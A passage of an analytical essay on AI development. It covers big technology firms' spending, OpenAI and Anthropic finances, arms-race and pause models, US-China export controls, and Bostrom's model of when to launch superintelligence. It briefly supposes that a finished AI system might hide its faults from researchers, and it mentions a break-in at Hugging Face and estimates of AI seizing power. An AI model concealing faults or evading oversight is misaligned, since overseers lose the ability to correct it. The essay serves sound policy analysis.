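The largest investors are four technology companies that build data centres for themselves and for AI developers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined capital expenditure at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year before. The table shows their plans, as recorded by Fitzgerald; their nine-month spending, from a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026); and their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which repeats figures from the *Financial Times*.

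| Company | Planned for 2026 | Spent, January to September | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $176 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | $132 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $106 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $83 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $497 billion | −$26 billion |

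Over the nine months, the four companies' operations produced $498 billion in cash, almost exactly what they spent on capital. A year earlier, cash from operations exceeded capital spending by $144 billion. The companies could pay for the boom out of their own income until the summer of 2026, but in the third quarter they no longer could.

They have begun to raise outside capital. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. The four companies and the software firm Oracle also issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) from the Italian regional site LaC News24.

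The leading AI developers depend on outside capital to very different degrees.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Cash flow | $45 billion outflow expected in 2026 | $3.9 billion inflow in the first half of 2026 |
| Cash held | Over $100 billion (end of September) | $132 billion (end of June) |
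| Main basis | Press reports, partly from unnamed sources | Regulatory filing |

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the company's finances. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) gives OpenAI's original forecast as $25 billion and its 2025 outflow as $8 billion. OpenAI's revenue should reach $35 billion in 2026. If all of that revenue arrives as cash, investors' money will cover about 56% of OpenAI's spending.

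Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in cash in 2027 while its revenue triples to about $105 billion. Dina adds that a July company presentation, reported by the *Financial Times*, put the total shortfall for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. OpenAI's reserves would cover less than half of that.

OpenAI's forecasts deserve caution. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that in October the company gave its annualised revenue as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The quarterly loss also depends on how it is defined. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives $10.9 billion, while the $13.5 billion in the table includes pay in shares.

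Most of the $80.7 billion loss in Anthropic's accounts for six months was an accounting charge of $72.4 billion. The charge arose because investors had lent Anthropic money that they could convert into shares, and its debt to them grew on paper as the company became more valuable. Its operating loss for the same period was $0.7 billion. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it had spent little of its investors' money.

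Anthropic then raised much more in November, when it sold a record $81.3 billion of shares in its stock-market launch (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

Anthropic will need the money for its contracts. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), from a small news site, adds up the compute agreements named in the prospectus to about $637 billion, while Mowshowitz puts total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over seven years, they come to $91 billion to $114 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, so it can meet the contracts without new investors only if sales keep growing.

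These figures are evidence against Gries and Naudé's conclusion. Anthropic was a start-up in 2021, and within five years it had raised more than most governments could spend on such a project. Investors funded it because they could watch its revenue grow, which Gries and Naudé's model leaves out.

### What a planner would spend

Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, calculates how much the world as a whole should invest. In the model, a planner who knows how AI will develop divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner wants people to consume as much as possible over time, with earlier consumption counting for more. More effective compute automates a larger share of tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. Building very quickly costs extra, so the planner does not spend everything at once.

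With the standard settings of Epoch AI's model, the best level of investment is many times what companies spend now, because automating most work would be so valuable that even an expensive attempt would pay. This result depends on the assumption that enough compute will automate the work, which is the most disputed point.

A company should invest less than the planner even if it shares this view of AI. In the present-value example, a company that captured a fifth of the gains needed a 31 per cent chance of success, while a planner who counted all $10 trillion would need only 6 per cent. The planner also has no reason to wait for information, because GATE's basic version contains no uncertainty. But GATE leaves out accidents and misuse, which could make rapid investment worse for society than for the company. The gap between GATE's figure and actual spending therefore does not show that investors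 are making a mistake.

### The argument from interest rates

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used interest rates to test whether financial markets expect transformative AI. Their reasoning resembles Hanson's supply equation. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. With expected growth of 20 per cent a year, Hanson's numbers give a required return of 23 per cent. People also have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. A 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction adds about two percentage points to the required return.

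Interest rates after inflation should therefore be high if investors expect either outcome within the life of a long-term bond. These rates were low in 2023, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within the next few decades. They preferred interest rates to share prices as evidence because faster growth raises future profits but also makes investors discount them more heavily.

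Critics doubt that the market would correct such a mistake. A trader who is sure that AI will transform the economy in ten years may lose money for most of that time. The eventual winnings would be worth little in a world of plenty and nothing after a catastrophe. The prediction about saving is also uncertain, because workers who expect machines to replace them may save more while they still have wages, which would push interest rates down.

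Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the market's reaction more directly by looking at US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall in the following weeks, whereas expectations of a boom or a catastrophe should raise them. They studied only a few releases, and other news was also moving the market at the time.

Bond yields were rising by October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). That fits the argument, but inflation, heavy government borrowing or AI companies competing for savings would also raise yields.

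Higher discount rates make projects with distant payoffs harder to fund. In the present-value example, if success takes five years, raising the rate to 20 per cent increases the probability of success needed to break even from 31 to 37 per cent. If success takes ten years at the same rate and yearly cost, the project loses money even if success is certain.

### What would make funding stop

Investors have already become more selective. The four large technology companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day at the end of October 2026, and Alphabet, whose search business was slowing, fell 13 per cent. OpenAI cut its funding target from $30 billion to $20 billion and, according to the *Financial Times*, had raised only about $15 billion by early December. Anthropic's shares rose by a third on their first day, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, but by early December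 it was worth $1.4 trillion, less than at the offer price.

The companies also finance one another, which could make a downturn spread. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from Nvidia and SpaceXAI. Nvidia and two other chipmakers are backing Meta's share sale. If customers bought less AI, the chipmakers would lose sales while their investments lost value, leaving them less money to support the next round of funding.

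Even so, the spending would not end quickly if outside investors refused to fund it. The four large companies generate cash from their operations at a rate of about $660 billion a year, roughly nine tenths of their planned capital expenditure for 2026. Anthropic has reserves of about $210 billion, including the proceeds of its share sale, and OpenAI's reserves would last more than two years at the rate at which it expects to draw on them in 2027.

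A real stop would happen only if current products became unprofitable, for example because free models were good enough for most customers, or if a backlash restricted what companies could build or sell. A company might also choose to slow down. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Dario Amodei promising to take as long as necessary over training and release, whatever the business pressure. Anthropic's shareholders have therefore accepted some risk of delay, at least nominally.

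Growth in spending is easier to slow. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could spend $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations will bring in. If that covers roughly the same companies, spending would rise 1.6-fold, and the computing power it buys about 2.1-fold. Without outside money, spending could rise nearly 1.4-fold, to about $1,000 billion, and buy about 1.8 times as much computing power as the year before. If those rates lasted and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, an AI that needed ten times as much effective compute as expected would arrive about 1.4 years late without outside money, compared with 1.3 years late with it. Spending would stop growing only if the companies' own income stopped growing too, or if their shareholders demanded the cash.

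## How do cost and difficulty change what states do?

An investor can abandon a project that seems unlikely to pay, but a government may continue with it for fear that a rival will finish first. Higher costs reduce the number of competitors in such a race, but they also make a lead harder to overturn and give the leader a way to hold others back.

### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster.

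A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it does not care who wins.

Suppose µ and e are both 1, and two teams each choose a safety level of 0.8 without knowing how capable they or their rivals are. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because its AI is now slightly more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger, so both teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, at a safety level of 0.5. The probability of a disaster is then one half, and each team has a 25 per cent chance of succeeding, compared with 50 per cent if both had stayed fully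 safe.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. When e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose 0.4, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.1, and would do so because it prefers a small chance of success to none. The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to some variations.

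| Race | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Skill counts for more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity (e) always makes the race safer. So does a higher µ, because a team then gains less by cutting safety. Ignorance of capabilities is safest in every row. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it reduces the danger when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five.

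If a state's place in the race depends mainly on how many chips it can afford, µ is high and an expensive race may be relatively safe. But safety measures can use chips too. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn expect racing developers to avoid control methods that need a lot of computation (*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, 2018). The scarcer compute becomes, the more a developer gains by skipping these methods.

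In the model, each team makes a single choice and knows how much danger each precaution removes. No government knows this. The percentages can therefore be used to compare races, but not to estimate the risk in a real one.

### A catastrophe that both sides share

Under standard option theory, it is usually better to wait when an irreversible investment is very risky. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this is not true when a disaster would hurt both competitors equally. His model has two equally capable, risk-neutral states. The first to deploy advanced AI takes nearly all the benefits, and more time spent on safety research raises the probability π that the AI is safe.

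*payoff from leading = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I*

*payoff from following = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D*

V is the value of the AI, S is the follower's share of it, D is each state's loss from a disaster, and I is the investment only the leader makes. The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion and the follower gets none of it. The investment is $0.1 trillion, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each state $20 trillion. The expected loss is $3.3 trillion from leading and $4 trillion from following, so each state would rather lead, even at an expected loss. The next table shows how large the prize must be to justify deployment on different grounds.

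| Reason to deploy | Starting example | Disaster twice as costly | Investment ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid coming second | $0.125 trillion | $0.125 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Deployment benefits the leader | $5.1 trillion | $10.1 trillion | $6.25 trillion |
| Deployment benefits the two states together | $10.1 trillion | $20.1 trillion | $11.25 trillion |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens it. A higher investment cost raises both limits by the same amount, so the range stays $5 trillion wide but starts at a larger prize. High costs therefore deter a state only if the prize is fairly small and the money is still unspent. Once both states have built the system, neither saves much by letting the other go first.

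The problem gets worse when a state believes it is more cautious than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own AI has an 85 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 75 per cent. It would calculate that deploying first lowers the expected cost of disaster by $2 trillion, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who lead Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

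Tan's argument is weak because it compares leading only with following a rival who deploys at the same moment, and omits the case where neither state deploys and neither loses anything. Suppose a year of safety research would raise π to 90 per cent, after which each state would have an even chance of going first. A state that waits expects to lose $1.6 trillion if its rival also waits, and $4 trillion if its rival deploys at once. Deploying now loses $3.3 trillion, so waiting is better unless the rival is more than 71 per cent likely to deploy. If the disaster costs $40 trillion, that threshold rises to 84 per cent. In this case a larger disaster favours waiting, the opposite of Tan's result. Tan says that his model covers a race already under way, and leaves to future work the question of what the option to wait is worth.

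### What would restore waiting

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is a treaty that shares the gains. In the starting example, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives about 49 per cent of the prize. The second is private liability, under which a developer deposits money before deployment and forfeits the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate.

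Tan's formula sets the deposit at twice the cost of a disaster to each state, or $40 trillion here. He admits that nobody could pay this but argues that smaller deposits would still help. However, his formula assumes the leader loses the deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, while the scheme he describes takes the money whether or not the AI is safe. If the leader were certain to lose the deposit, Tan's equations would require $8 trillion, which is still unrealistic.

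Reliable monitoring would help early in a race, because a leader that could see its rival was years behind would know it had time to work on safety. Near the end it could do harm, because a state that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with shared gains. He doubts that a smaller disaster would slow the race unless it persuaded governments to adopt such measures.

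*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that are still choosing whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A simplified version of the model assumes that a racing state always beats a paused one, that two states making the same choice have equal chances of winning, and that winning safely is worth 1.

| Outcome for one state | If catastrophe costs 1 | If catastrophe costs 4 |
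|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races while the rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| It pauses while the rival races | −0.15 | −0.60 |

When catastrophe costs 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, but when it costs 4, a state does best by copying its rival. The change happens when catastrophe costs about 2.3 times the value of a safe win. Above that, the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues' case for a moratorium holds in the first two rows, and Tan's conclusion holds in the last two, where the rival is already racing.

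In the full model, a pause is hardest to sustain when the two states are nearly level. It is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when states are unsure whether superintelligence is possible at all. Rising difficulty could help sustain a pause by adding to this uncertainty, since a state has less reason to race towards something it may never reach.

Roussel and colleagues concede that there is currently little room for a moratorium, but think growing concern is creating more. They cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Governments may not share that view. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its contributors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

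### Fewer and larger projects

Rising costs have already reduced the number of competitors. According to Chan and colleagues, leading AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. Roussel and colleagues model only two states, on the grounds that few places have the necessary chips and talent. In the first column of the Armstrong table, going from five competitors to two cuts the risk of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent.

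But the last two competitors are the hardest to remove. In 2025 the head of China's Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. That is about what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026 alone, so one Chinese company can raise money on a comparable scale.

High costs also make a lead more valuable, because rivals need longer to raise the money and build the data centres to catch up. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might threaten or take pre-emptive action. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, high costs reduce the number of teams but increase the enmity between them. When two teams know nothing of each other's capability, halving the enmity removes the danger completely, whereas going from five teams to two does not.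 High costs may therefore not make the race much safer if they leave two bitter enemies in it.

Large projects are at least easier to detect. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors checking an agreement to limit AI development would need similar records, but those records would not reveal better algorithms running on existing chips. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their newest systems internally first, so AI could take over much of the research before outsiders noticed.

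### Export controls as a cost imposed on rivals

A state can slow a rival's progress mainly because that progress requires huge numbers of chips as well as clever ideas. The United States controls much of the chip supply, so its export rules can make progress slower and more expensive for China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have responded by renting computing power in Southeast Asia.

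A rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 targets these rentals. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly.

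The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). If the US restriction cut off the whole quarter while Chinese effective compute was growing 13.5-fold a year, it would set China back about six weeks. If effective compute was growing only 1.95-fold a year, the setback would be about five months. Export controls therefore delay a rival longer when progress is slow.

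A lasting limit on growth does more damage than a single loss. Suppose the leader's compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the rival's grows 2.1-fold, and both benefit from a threefold yearly gain in algorithms. The rival then falls another three and a half months behind each year. This calculation favors the rival, because it assumes that the rival's algorithms improve equally fast with fewer chips for experiments.

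Export controls can raise the price of computing power as well as limit its quantity. In an interview with Fox News, Donald Trump suggested that the United States might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). If new chips provide 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar each year, and old ones keep their price, a buyer limited to chips two or three years old pays 1.7 to 2.2 times as much for the same computing power. A determined government could cover that difference with subsidies, but subsidies would help less if the number of chips were limited.

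Some chips also get past the controls. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that four Chinese companies built their latest models with Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The claim needs confirmation. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China.

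States can also avoid the cost of discovery through espionage, though there is little public evidence of successful theft. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American security services suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusations a smear. Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

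### Falling costs for followers

Anything that makes older capabilities cheaper weakens both export controls and agreements. In the earlier example, better algorithms and hardware cut the cost of matching a given model by a factor of about 3.9 a year. Suppose two states agreed to ban training runs that cost more than $1 billion. Three years later, a developer could reach the forbidden capability for about $17 million. A treaty would have to lower its limit repeatedly and monitor many more projects each time.

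Chinese policy encourages this spread. Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, which would give developing nations an alternative to expensive Western systems (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Singh cites a source at one laboratory who says Chinese developers worry that the United States will restrict their open models in response.

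Cheap imitation adds competitors, which usually makes a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It also shrinks the reward for winning, which makes waiting more attractive in the models of Tan and of Roussel and colleagues. Chan and colleagues add that wide access to AI could stop any single state or company from gaining unchecked power. These benefits depend on followers staying close behind. If the leader's progress is speeding up sharply, even a follower three months behind may be too far back to matter.

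### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, after weeks of public calls for stricter rules on AI, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They could not settle on a name for the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government announcing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

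Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they would keep competing and should have no illusions about their differences. The new export rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, came out six days later. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

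The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision made with AI, and not to let AI take major military action by itself. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said more generally that Xi had called on the two countries to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts.

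None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI or how much it spends. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI needed careful handling but that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that stifled it. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, which is how a state reasons when it expects its rival to keep racing.

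The incident channel could still help a government learn quickly that an alarming event was an accident, making it less likely to respond as if it were an attack. Shared testing methods might also give each side a better idea of how cautious the other is, which would weaken the belief that only one's own AI can be trusted. But neither measure would change the payoffs in Tan's model, because neither shares the gains or penalizes a developer for an unsafe deployment.

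### Does delay favour authoritarian states?

A common objection to slowing down is that China would benefit. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a one-sided American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that the longer advanced AI takes, whatever the cause, the more likely it is that Chinese companies will overtake American ones and that China will make its own advanced chips. A later transition would probably also depend more on mass-producing chips, and China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly.

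The note's two contributors each estimated how good the future would be if AI were doing all AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045, assuming that AI did not seize power. The first four rows below use the first contributor's figures. "Extreme concentration" means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
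| The United States gains one | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Extreme concentration under Chinese dominance | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Extreme concentration under American dominance | 19% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Value of the future, first contributor (2035 = 100) | 78 | 100 | 52 |
| Value of the future, second contributor (2035 = 100) | 65 | 100 | 63 |

Both contributors think a transition in 2035 would be better than one in 2027, even though China would have more influence. A later transition would probably be slower, giving American institutions more time to prevent a small group from seizing power. By 2045, the greater chance of Chinese dominance outweighs this benefit. Forethought also expects the risk of AI seizing power to be lower on longer timelines. The table leaves this out, and including it would strengthen the case for delay.

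The results depend heavily on the first contributor's estimate that the risk of extreme concentration is about 50 per cent if China dominates. If that figure were 20 per cent, the combined risk would be about 21 per cent in 2027, 12 per cent in 2035 and 12 per cent in 2045, and the longest delay would no longer look worse on this measure. Forethought calls the note rough and says the same people might have favoured 2027 if they had made their estimates on another day.

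These estimates are for delays that affect both countries, such as those from harder research or more expensive chips. If the United States paused alone, it would lose its lead much faster. If both countries paused and could check on each other, the gap might hardly change, although China could use the time to build up its own chip industry.

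## How long would it be worth waiting for a safer transition?

A delay gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. The best length of delay depends on how quickly safety improves, how many people die each year, and whether future generations count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates the best delay only for people alive today. He compares them to a patient deciding when to have a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease.

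### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07 per cent, and people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

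*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

The break-even risk is about 97 per cent, but it would be 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

The 97 per cent figure counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years at full value, and 40 years are worth about 18, so the potential gain from a launch is much smaller. People may also value ten extra years more in a short life than in a very long one. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. The next table applies Bostrom's assumptions about these preferences to the choice between launching now and never launching.

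| Assumptions | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% |
| People discount future years at 3% | 44% |
| They also expect life after launch to be twice as good | 72% |
| They also value extra years less the longer they live | 61% |

The calculation also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower. It does not include outcomes worse than death, such as everyone else living in servitude to the few people who control AI. Bostrom has told critics that he did not mean the calculation to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable.

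### A rule for when to launch

Suppose people die at a yearly rate m, and safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe, p, at a yearly rate s. Suppose also that life after a safe launch would be so much longer or better than life now that only the chance of reaching it matters. For someone alive today, that chance is the probability of surviving until the launch times the probability that the launch goes well.

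Each further year of waiting lowers the first probability by a proportion m. It raises the second by a proportion s × p / (1 − p), because the risk falls by s × p and the chance of success was 1 − p. The best time to launch is when the gain has shrunk to the size of the loss:

*s × p / (1 − p) = m, which gives p = m / (m + s)*

People should wait if the risk is higher than this and launch if it is lower. Bostrom sets m at 2.5 per cent, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. The table starts from a risk of 50 per cent.

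| Rate of safety progress (s) | Launch when risk reaches | Wait | Chance that a person alive today reaches the good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 33% | 8 years | 54% |
| 10% | 20% | 9 years | 64% |
| 30% | 7.7% | 6 years | 79% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 3 years | 90% |

When s is 10 per cent, the risk halves about every seven years, and when s is 100 per cent, about every eight months. The wait is longest when s is between 8 and 9 per cent. When progress is much slower, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths during the delay. With s at 1 per cent, a year's delay improves the chance of a safe launch by only about 1 per cent, while 2.5 per cent of people die. Much faster progress also shortens the wait, because the risk soon becomes low. With s at 100 per cent, further improvement after three years would save fewer people than would die during the delay.

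The value of 2.5 per cent for m is too high for the near future. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, with s at 10 per cent, the best wait would be nearly 20 years instead of 9. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so on these assumptions the best wait is between those two figures.

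### Bostrom's estimates

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. The next table shows some of these delays for a starting risk of 50 per cent. Each column of delays after the first adds an assumption to those used in the column to its left.

| Fall in risk per year | All years count equally | 3% discounting | Life twice as good after launch | Extra years worth less | Risk at launch (all assumptions) |
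|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | Never launch | No wait | No wait | 50% |
| 1% | No wait | 29 years | No wait | 4.4 years | 48% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1% |

Discounting on its own lengthens the wait, especially when safety improves slowly, because it shrinks the distant benefits of a launch but barely affects the immediate danger. A better life after the launch shortens the wait. If that life is good enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want it sooner. In the simplified rule, the discount rate then adds to m. With s at 10 per cent, a 3 per cent discount rate raises the highest acceptable risk from 20 to 35 per cent. Above that level it is better to wait, however good the future would be.

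The best wait is also longer when the starting risk is higher. If risk falls by 10 per cent a year and all the assumptions apply, the best wait is zero at a starting risk of 5 per cent, about a year at 20 per cent, and 14 years at 95 per cent. One published figure appears to be a misprint. The paper gives a wait of 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, with all years counting equally, but its formula gives about 31 years.

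Bostrom chose the rates of safety progress to cover a wide range. Nobody has measured the actual rate or knows the starting risk. His tables therefore show how the best delay depends on these two numbers, but they cannot determine how long that delay should be.

### Fast development, then a short pause

Safety research probably will not advance at a constant rate. Until superintelligence exists, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on a superintelligent one. Once it exists, they can test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of safety progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

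In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first three and a half months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent a year for the following five years, and 2 per cent a year after that. A starting risk of 50 per cent would fall to 35 per cent after three and a half months and 26 per cent a year later. Once progress slows to 5 per cent a year, the simplified rule favours launching at any risk below 33 per cent. The risk is already below that level, so the pause should end after about 1.3 years. Bostrom's full model gives the same answer.

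At 5 per cent a year, the same reduction would take almost 13 years without the finished system. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly towards superintelligence and then pausing before deploying it, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The case for this is much weaker if researchers learn little from the finished system, or if it can hide its faults from them.

The pause may also be dangerous, because a system can cause harm before anyone deploys it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Bostrom considers the related possibility that AI just short of superintelligence makes the world more dangerous through new weapons or war. If this doubled the death rate, then with a starting risk of 80 per cent, the best pause in the scenario above would fall from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

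Safety tests would let developers adjust the length of the pause to the results, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on them. Bostrom models occasional tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent.

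Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause would be for the leading developer to give up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up, but the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead. In the scenario above, a three-month pause would reduce the risk by about a quarter. A government ban could last longer, but Bostrom warns that it might push the work into military programmes or become permanent. He thinks an international ban would be even more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere. A short agreed halt to large training runs, with inspectors checking the biggest data centres, might avoid some of these problems if rivals also waited.

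### Delay that nobody chooses

In Bostrom's model, the harder superintelligence is to build, the longer the wait before it becomes possible, whether or not anyone wants a pause. The next table shows the best deliberate pause after that wait, if safety work reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year in the meantime.

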